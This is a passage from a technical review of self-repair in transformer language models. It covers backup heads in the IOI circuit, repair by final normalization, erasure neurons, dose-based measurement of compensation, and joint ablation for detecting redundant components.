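Early and very late layers showed little relation between contribution and compensation. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the logit, so there was almost no direct contribution to restore. Very late layers have few layers after them that could compensate. The peak in between therefore partly reflects how the network works and partly where this method can detect compensation.

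### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated one attention head at a time on The Pile, a large collection of varied text, because removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention and factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text a language model processes. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for others such as Llama-7B.

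They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Self-repair counts every change in the logit except the loss of the head's own contribution, including any change from the final normalization step. In the earlier example, a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and self-repair was 0.3. If the logit had risen by 0.1 instead of falling by 0.2, self-repair would have been $0.1 - (-0.5) = 0.6$, more than the head had contributed. The table shows the range of possible outcomes for such a head.

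| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The response overshot |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components made the loss worse |

For a head that normally lowers the correct logit, the signs reverse, so a negative value means the network has restored part of that reduction.

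Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over many tokens and found it in every model family they tested, especially for heads in later layers, though it was usually partial. Because a given head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% to which it contributed most, so their averages don't describe its effect on typical text.

The results for individual tokens were much less orderly. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but on single tokens the response ranged from almost nothing to far more than the head's contribution. For the other two, there was no clear relation between the head's contribution and the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that McGrath and colleagues found such a weak relation because removing whole layers was too drastic, but the relation was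 no clearer when they removed single heads.

This noise makes it hard to state what percentage of a head's contribution the network restores. If a head contributes only 0.01 to the logit on some token and the rest of the network happens to change the logit by 0.3, self-repair is 3,000% of the contribution. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore keep only the tokens with large contributions and clip the percentages to between 0% and 100%, but they warn that these choices strongly affect the result.

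Previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, and induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, may be exceptions. Rushing and Nanda observe informally that the network doesn't seem to repair their loss.

The amount of self-repair can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies this measure to one of GPT-2 small's name movers as the model is fine-tuned on IOI sentences. Self-repair of the head grew roughly in proportion to training time until behaviour shifted abruptly. This is an initial result for a single head.

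### When later components make the loss worse

Rushing and Nanda call the last case in the table *downstream breakage*. The ablated head added to the logit, and later components contribute less without it, so the logit falls by more than the head had added. They define breakage mainly to separate it from self-repair and don't study it further.

Such losses can be large in the IOI circuit. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name write little directly to the output, but when Gong and colleagues ablated them together, the logit difference fell by 1.31. Ablating the circuit's induction heads lowered it by 1.34, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28. Judged by ablation alone, the name movers, which write the answer, would seem much less important than heads that only contribute indirectly.

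Self-repair and breakage can also occur in the same run. If one later head adds 0.4 more to the logit after an ablation and another adds 0.4 less, the measured self-repair is 0, just as if neither had responded. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to block some of the responses and see how the logit changes.

### Do larger models compensate less?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the responses in this way and compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used the IOI task and targeted *retrieval heads*, which have much the same role as GPT-2 small's name movers.

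They split the result of each ablation into five quantities:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ is the resulting fall in the logit difference. The other three terms measure repair. $R$ comes from *copy-suppression heads*, which normally lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict and may lower it less after the ablation. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. If any of these three terms is negative, it adds to the damage.

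In GPT-2 XL, zero-ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. The copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this, and other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

Gupta and colleagues chose ablations that removed about 0.8 logits in each Pythia model, because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models. They selected these ablations on one set of prompts and measured the effects on 2,000 others. They repeated the runs with the main backup heads frozen, and again with the copy-suppression heads frozen as well. The share restored is $(D - H)/D$, and a negative fall means the logit difference rose.

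| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

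The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the three larger ones restored less than half of it. In a separate comparison at a removed contribution of 0.5, the smallest model repaired about 0.55 and the largest about 0.12.

The larger models can still have working backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07, but freezing the main backup heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.30. The net response may have been small because other heads changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit. The response was also spread more widely, with 34 heads needed to cover 90% of the positive changes, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether cancellation explains the difference.

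The last column supports the same conclusion. With both groups frozen, the logit difference in the three largest models fell by more than the ablated heads had contributed. Other parts of the network must have increased the drop, so repair and further damage happened at the same time in these models.

These experiments used zero ablation, so some of the difference between models could come from how unnatural a zero is in each. But the pattern also appeared when Gupta and colleagues kept the heads running but stored their weights at very low precision, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. In that test, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. Models from another family, OPT, showed a similar trend.

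Size is not the only factor. Pythia-6.9B restored 32% of the loss on IOI, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that a Chinchilla model of similar size restored about 70% when they ablated whole layers on factual prompts. Gupta and colleagues studied only one task, built from fixed sentence patterns, and tested only one trained model of each size. Their result is good evidence that compensation on this task weakens with size in Pythia, but weak evidence about other models or tasks.

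### Compensation that direct effects don't show

All these measurements of self-repair count only the repair of a component's direct contribution to the output. Suppose that an early head detects that "John" has occurred before, and that a second early head does this instead when the first is ablated. Later heads receive the same information as before, so the logit doesn't change and the total effect is 0. The direct effect is also 0, because neither early head writes to the logit directly. The measured self-repair is therefore 0, the same as for a head that does nothing, even though the network has compensated completely.

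The method therefore favours late layers, where components write most directly to the output. Rushing and Nanda describe this as a strong limitation of their work and say it's unclear whether their findings extend to other functions of attention heads. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the features, or information, that an ablated layer would have supplied for further layers to use.

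Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, instead measured the total effect of the components that respond. They had models judge whether statements are true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact. In each of four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they found one or two MLP neurons that carry 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

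They varied the signal in these core neurons between its value for the original statement and its value for the paired one. At each setting, they replaced the activation of a later direction in the network with its value on the paired statement under the matching disturbance. All layers after that direction could respond, so the change in the verdict included the direction's indirect effects. Comparing these changes across settings shows whether the direction supports the right verdict more strongly as the core signal weakens.

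The contributions of 68 out of 81 later directions changed roughly in proportion to the change in the core signal. The change offset the loss in 52 of these directions and added to the loss in the other 16. Most of the directions tested in Llama-3-8B were in layers 19 to 24 of 32, so compensation is not confined to the last few layers.

This comes closer to measuring compensation throughout the network, but it also favours components that affect the answer directly, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that visibly raise or lower words such as "true" and "false" in the output. They also studied only one task at one token position. Their results don't show what share of the loss the network restored, because the changes in individual directions overlap and can't be summed.

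Instead of looking at the output, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. It averaged about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens in five of seven model families. Each layer partly undid what the previous one had just added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network.

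How much it undoes depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. If $c_i$ and $c_{i+1}$ are the two layers' contributions, the second removes this fraction of the first:

$$-\frac{c_i \cdot c_{i+1}}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2} = -\cos(c_i, c_{i+1})\,\frac{\lVert c_{i+1} \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

If two successive layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second cancels 20% of what the first wrote. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer should therefore weaken the next layer's correction, so the residual stream loses less than the ablated layer had written. This would be compensation in early and middle layers, where measuring direct effects on the output reveals little.

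The measurements don't show how much of a model's performance this kind of correction between neighbouring layers preserves. The correction was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2 still has backup heads, so self-repair can't require it.

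## What produces the compensation?

A network can make up for a lost contribution in several ways. The final normalization step can amplify whatever is left in the residual stream. Later components that were cancelling the ablated component's output can have less to cancel. Other components, such as GPT-2 small's backup heads, can add more in the same direction. Normalization is the best understood of these, because a short formula describes it. Researchers disagree about whether the other responses are reactions to damage or something that later components do all the time.

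### Repair by normalization

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining components' contributions to the logits.

Rushing and Nanda work out the size of this effect for a simple case. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run side by side on the same input, so a head in the last layer has nothing after it except the normalization. Let $S$ be the normalization factor in the undamaged run, $S'$ the factor after the ablation and $\ell$ the original logit of the correct token. Let $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ be the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original factor. The new logit is $\frac{S}{S'}(\ell + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$, so the change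 is

$$\Delta\ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Then

$$\Delta\ell = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29 even though no component has reacted. With a ratio of about 1.034, the logit wouldn't fall at all, and with a higher ratio it would rise.

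The amount repaired depends on the whole logit and hardly at all on what the head contributed. If the head had contributed only 0.1 and the ratio were still 1.02, normalization would have restored 0.298, about three times the loss. This is one reason self-repair can overshoot.

Normalization rescales the logits of all tokens by the same factor, so it makes the model more confident without changing which token ranks first. It also changes a logit difference less than a single large logit. At a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 between two tokens grows by 0.2, but GPT-2 small's average gap of 3.56 on the IOI task grows by 0.07.

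Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation shortens the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. Removing a vector that points the same way as the rest of the sum shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point that way and lengthen it again. The effect should be stronger on tokens where the head contributes a lot, since other components probably favour the same token there.

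The ratio was measured for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where this head contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had also been raising it. But zero ablation isn't always the most disruptive method, since all three changed the normalization factor by similar amounts for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small.

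Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where it matters most. They clipped the percentages before averaging, so the figure could mean that normalization restores about 30% of the effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. In places they also describe the figure as a share of *self-repair*, which is smaller than the direct effect whenever the repair is incomplete. They advise reading it as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a measurement.

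This part of the repair is a by-product of arithmetic that would happen in any network with such a normalization step. The finding changed the researchers' view of self-repair, which they had at first assumed was purposeful in some sense. They warn that other cases may also turn out to be uninteresting results of pushing a model off-distribution.

Normalization doesn't explain most of the backup heads' compensation, however. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers, ablating a backup head did more damage than it had with the name movers intact. They repeated the test with every normalization factor frozen at its original value, and about 80% of that increase remained.

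### Repair by cancelling less

Suppose a component P adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Zero-ablating P leaves N with nothing to cancel, so N's contribution also goes to 0. The logit falls by only 0.3, although P's direct effect was 1, so the measured self-repair is 0.7.

This example is from Rushing and Nanda, who call N's effect *erasure* and the loss of it *anti-erasure*. This compensation occurs only if N responds to P itself. If some earlier component drove both P and N, removing P would leave N's −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

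The hydra effect experiments had already shown this behavior in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They resample-ablated a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They then took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and picked out the neuron that repaired the most on each token. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit, so measuring only whole layers would not have revealed the erasure inside it.

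A few neurons can account for much of the repair. An MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens where a late head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect. The neurons that do this vary with the prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Anti-erasure by a few neurons is only part of what happens in these layers. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a layer change their contributions by small amounts that mostly cancel out, but whose absolute values add up to a non-negligible total. In Llama-7B, only the strongest neuron was typically an erasing neuron. The next strongest didn't usually lower the correct logit to begin with, so they must have repaired the loss in some other way.

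Attention heads can erase as well. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of the token the model is about to predict. This head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. The name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the layer-10 head then lowers the logit of "Mary". If an experimenter ablates the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the layer-10 head suppresses it less. Part of the apparent recovery of the right answer comes from this reduced suppression.

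### Do later components react to the damage?

Anti-erasure requires no new behavior after an ablation, because N always subtracts 0.7 times whatever P writes. Backup heads seem different because they appear to take over a function that another head used to perform.

McGrath and colleagues contrast erasure with self-repair using a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$. Here $x$ is a component that normally copies the input $u$, and $f$ is the response of a later component. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is 0 whether or not $x$ is ablated. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the output is always $u$. In this model, the later component works like a switch that turns on when $x$ differs from $u$.

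But another rule gives the same results. If $f = u - x$, the later component also contributes 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is zero. An ordinary zero ablation compares only these two conditions, so it can't tell a switch from a fixed coupling. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to damage $x$ partially:

| Value of $x$ | Response of a switch | Response of a fixed coupling |
|---|---|---|
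| $u$ (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| $u/2$ | $u$ | $u/2$ |
| 0 (ablated) | $u$ | $u$ |

#### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on the core neurons that carry about half of a model's true-or-false verdict. For each pair of statements, one true and one false, they moved the core neurons' activations along the line between the values for the two statements. They call the position on this line the *dose*, $\lambda$.

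Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the prompt under study and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ corresponds to the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint value, which doesn't favour either verdict. At $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's value, so its signal is fully inverted.

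Any ablation of the neuron also sets it to some value, so every ablation has a position on this axis. Suppose that the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and that its average over the dataset is 2:

| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

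Mean ablation removes the signal, as intended. Zero ablation pushes both prompts towards "false", even though an experimenter may think of it as removing the neuron. On the true statement, it more than inverts the signal, taking it further towards "false" than the false statement itself would. On the false statement, it strengthens the original signal.

The dose also varies from pair to pair, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations. If they were 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation would give a dose of −20 on one prompt and +20 on the other. Mean ablation has the same problem to a lesser degree. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, its dose averaged about 0 but was as large as 5.1 on some pairs. With resample ablation, the dose depends on whether the randomly drawn replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, which leaves the signal roughly unchanged, or the opposite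 kind, which roughly inverts it.

They suggest that this explains part of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, and the dose varies between prompts and draws, the response will look erratic even when the rule behind it is simple. This is plausible for tasks with two opposite answers, but Rushing and Nanda found the noise on ordinary text, where there is usually no partner prompt from which to calculate a dose.

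#### A roughly linear response

For each later direction $r$, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it supports the correct verdict at several doses. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, they describe the result with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the support the direction gives when the core signal is absent. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how that support changes with the core signal. A direction with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*, because it supports the verdict more as the core signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is called a *relay*. Rushing and Nanda's component N is a counterweight with no constant term.

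Here are the fitted lines for three neurons, with the average contribution to the correct verdict in logits:

| Neuron | $\mathrm{own}_r$ | $\gamma_r$ | Intact ($\lambda = 1$) | Signal removed ($\lambda = 0$) | Signal inverted ($\lambda = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 23, no. 8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
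| Mistral-7B, layer 24, no. 5072 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.028 |

The Llama neuron opposes the correct verdict in the undamaged model but supports it once the core signal is inverted. The last neuron is a relay, whose support shrinks along with the core signal. The Mistral neuron in the middle row is a counterweight, but it would look dormant to anyone who studied only the undamaged model. Its contribution there is almost exactly 0, and the contribution at one dose doesn't determine the slope.

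The contributions of 68 of the 81 directions followed the core signal. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two doses in between. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at those two doses, depending on the model.

A curve with a quadratic term fit better than a straight line. Its squared error, relative to the measurement uncertainty, was about six times smaller, although the slopes changed by less than 3%. The response is therefore smooth and nearly, but not exactly, straight. Beyond full inversion it levels off, and for most directions it no longer follows the line.

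This is good evidence against a single sharp switch, but weaker evidence about any one prompt, because each point averages roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt, the average could still look like a straight line.

Another result suggests that the slopes come from the trained network rather than the experiment. Using only the model's weights, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction a core neuron writes with the directions each later component reads. Better-aligned components tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it predicts a component's contribution in the undamaged model about as well as it predicts how steep the slope is.

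Normalization plays almost no part in these results. It multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support, which is what happened with the Llama neuron. For one example neuron in each of three models, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change. The estimate for ordinary ablations can be higher, at 30%, because deleting a signal usually shortens the residual stream, while exchanging it for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit doesn't apply to deletion.

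#### The same test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues had selected the components for the true-or-false experiments themselves, by looking for directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They therefore repeated the test on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, whose heads other researchers had already identified. The core was the two name movers in layer 9, and ten of the circuit's heads come after them, in layers 10 and 11.

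Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup heads, the third name mover and the copy-suppression head in layer 10. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the strongest backup head. Two other backup heads showed no measurable slope.

The remaining head, the second negative name mover, moved first one way and then the other as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding mainly to the copy-suppression head, which was responding to the name movers. When they controlled the copy-suppression head together with the core, a linear fit explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%. This supports their explanation of the exception, but it also shows that whether a component follows the law can depend on what the experimenter includes in the core.

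The weights are some evidence of how the backup heads respond. An attention head's query weights help determine where it attends, and its other weights determine what it can find there and what it copies. Only the query weights predicted the size of the slopes in the ten heads, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The name movers' output therefore seems to affect where later heads attend, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only ten heads.

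#### Are backups dormant?

According to Gong and colleagues, removing the main heads activates dormant backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues instead describe the same backup heads as having a fixed coupling to the name movers, which the ablation reveals without activating anything.

Measurements of the backup heads agree with each other more than descriptions of them do. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads already support the correct name before any ablation, so as a group they aren't dormant. The heads' response also grew as the experimenters removed more of the name movers, as expected if the coupling is fixed.

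Even their theoretical example of a perfectly dormant backup turns out to be a counterweight. In this example, a signal reaches the output with the strength

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the main components are present and 0 if they are missing, and $b$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. While $q = 1$, ablating the backup has no effect at all. When $q = 0$, the backup supplies the whole signal. Now let $q$ take values in between, as a partial ablation would. The backup then supplies $1 - q$, which grows in a straight line as the main signal weakens. By the definition of Ahmad and colleagues, this is a negative slope that was there all along.

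The two accounts would differ on a component that has no slope near the intact state and becomes active only after heavier damage. Ahmad and colleagues say that such a component would refute their general conjecture about compensation, and that they can't rule one out. They found none in their tests, which cover only one answer position in one task, plus ten heads in GPT-2 small.

Both groups also agree that measuring single components in an undamaged model can miss a backup. The slope $\gamma_r$ relates two components, so finding it requires changing the core and measuring the later component. If the response is close to linear, a small change is enough, and the experimenter can stay within the range of natural activations. A true switch would be detectable only under damage severe enough to also create off-distribution states.

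For the components tested so far, a fixed and gradual coupling fits the evidence better than a reaction to damage. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation is too broad. It leaves out normalization, which repairs losses without any coupling between components, and it rests on only a few tasks. Rushing and Nanda had studied a much wider range of text and concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely.

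### Why would training produce this?

Nobody ablates a model's components during normal use, so it is unclear why training should make a network robust to ablation. McGrath and colleagues point out that backup capacity seems to waste parameters.

Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the reason, since a network that randomly loses parts during training benefits from having backups. But the Chinchilla model in which McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect was trained without any form of dropout, including methods that skip whole layers, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. The experiment didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without dropout, so dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

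McGrath and colleagues offer another possibility, which they call natural dropout. Each training step changes all of a network's weights at once, and some steps may temporarily break a component. A network whose other components can compensate for the broken one would lose less performance in the meantime. They stress that this is conjecture. They also mention an alternative that others have suggested, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

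Fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant doesn't seem to produce the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues used instruction-tuned models for their main experiments, but the base versions, which had only been pretrained, showed the same kind of response.

#### Iterative inference

Training may not select for robustness to ablation at all. According to the *iterative inference hypothesis*, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair would then be unsurprising, because a later layer would correct the error left by an ablation as it would any other error.

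A toy network shows how this works. Let the ideal logit be 10, and let each of four layers add half of whatever is still missing:

| Layer | Adds in the intact network | Adds after ablation of layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Total | 9.375 | 8.75 |

Ablating layer 1 removes a contribution of 5, but the logit falls by only 0.625, so the later layers make up for 87.5% of the loss. None of them has a special backup function. If layer 1 adds $v$, layer 2 adds $5 - 0.5v$, which is a line with a negative slope. In a network that works by gradual correction, many layers would therefore offset changes in earlier ones, so the hypothesis could explain the couplings that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

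Rushing and Nanda describe a version of this for attention heads. An early component writes a signal into the residual stream that a task, such as copying a name, is needed. Several later heads can perform the task. The earliest of them does so and also writes a signal that the task is complete, which keeps the others inactive. Ablating that head removes the completion signal, so the next capable head performs the task.

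Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Rushing and Nanda fed GPT-2 small's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads started to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that something between them in the network normally keeps the backups from acting on it.

In the other experiment, they added a head's output to its own input. Some heads then contributed less. For one such head in GPT-2 medium, the reduction was proportional to how much of its output they had added, as if the head added only what its input still lacked. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output. Rushing and Nanda report both kinds under the heading of support for the hypothesis, but a head that reinforces its own output doesn't reduce a remaining error.

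Other evidence counts against iterative inference as a general description of transformers. Models don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads. Some circuits also depend on a fixed order of steps. In the IOI circuit, certain heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, so they have to act before the name movers. A head in a later layer can't easily replace them.

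The hypothesis thus fits the last steps of a computation, where many components raise or lower the same logit, better than the early steps that supply those components with information. However, measuring direct effects detects repair mostly in late layers, so the pattern could partly come from the method.

#### Recovery from damaged inputs

Networks can also become robust to corrupted input without being trained on it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP blocks to continue correct number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They then tested the models on new sequences in which some numbers were blanked or replaced with wrong ones. The ten-layer model still gave the right continuation half of the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted.

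Activation patching traced the recovery through the layers. In the first layer, restoring the clean activation at a corrupted number affected the answer about 20 times as much as restoring it at an intact number. A few layers later, restoring the intact positions had the larger effect. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

After Garg and Beck fine-tuned the model on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it tolerated 90% corruption at the same level of accuracy, and its accuracy on clean sequences stayed above 99%. Deliberate damage during training therefore improved this kind of robustness but was not necessary for it. Dropout may likewise help self-repair without being necessary for it.

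One explanation could be redundancy in the data. A sequence with a constant step shows its rule in every pair of neighbouring numbers, so a network that combines evidence from many positions can lose some of them and still infer the rule. Ordinary text is redundant too, and a network might learn several overlapping ways to predict the same word because each is useful on its own. Ablating one would leave the others in place. Garg and Beck didn't test this idea, and they regard recovery from corrupted inputs as related to, but distinct from, repair after internal ablation.

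They did run one internal ablation, which comes closer to the question. Removing up to all eight attention heads in a single layer barely changed the model's accuracy on corrupted sequences. They averaged this result over layers, so it could hide one layer that matters a great deal. They also didn't compare direct and total effects, so it is unclear whether later layers compensated for the missing heads or the heads contributed little in the first place.

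## How can a component's role be found when others stand in for it?

When ablating a component changes little, either the component is unimportant or other components can do its work. The simplest example of the second possibility is an OR gate. Suppose that components A and B output $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 on the input under study, and that the network's output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

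$$Y = a + b - ab$$

Setting either $a$ or $b$ to 0 leaves $Y$ at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers $Y$ to 0.

*Joint ablation*, which removes several components at once, reveals what single ablations miss. Let $\Delta_A$ be the drop in output from ablating A, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the drop from ablating both. The *interaction term* is the part of the joint drop that the single drops don't account for:

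$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

The table compares the OR gate with an AND gate, which needs both components, and an adder, which sums them.

| Circuit | Output | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{AB}$ | $I_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | $a + b - ab$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Adder | $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A positive interaction indicates redundancy. A negative one means that the single ablations destroy some of the same output, so adding their effects counts that loss twice.

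In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and backup heads together lowers the logit difference by more than the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues found that the separate effects of these eleven heads sum to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30. Ablating only the three name movers lowers it by 0.28 and ablating only the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, so the interaction between the two groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$. For random sets of eleven heads, the separate effects roughly added up to the joint effect.

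### Why a component's effect has no single value

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard counterexample from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock broke it. An effect is *overdetermined* when it has several causes that are each sufficient to produce it.

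If Suzy's rock arrives first, only her rock breaks the bottle, although Billy's would have done so otherwise. This is *preemption*, and Mueller classes backup heads and the hydra effect as examples of it. In a network, it corresponds to a component B that acts only when A is missing:

$$Y = a + (1 - a)\,b$$

Multiplying this out gives $a + b - ab$, the formula for the OR gate, so ablations have the same effect on the output in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to measure what B contributes while A is working. Mueller says that simple ablation would discover the first cause in a case of preemption, but this holds only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup, ablating A doesn't change the output either.

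In the OR gate, ablating B has an effect of 0 if A is present, which shows what happens if only B fails. The effect is 1 if A is missing, which shows what B can do alone. Averaging over the two orders in which an experimenter could remove A and B gives 0.5, which is B's share of the credit. Neuron Shapley uses averages of this kind.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar functions usually add to each other's effects, so each still has some effect of its own. But researchers often use a cutoff to decide which components belong to a circuit, and a redundant component's effect can easily fall below it. Mueller also warned that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case circuits would systematically omit the components that store the more redundant kinds.

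Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are too many. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets in total. Experimenters therefore need a way to choose which combinations to test.

### Ablating a component after removing the main ones

If an experimenter already knows the main components for a task, they can look for backups by checking which other components become more important without them. Gong and colleagues call their version *conditional co-ablation*:

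1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole main set and store the resulting logits as a new reference.
4. Keep the main set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and measure the change from the new reference.
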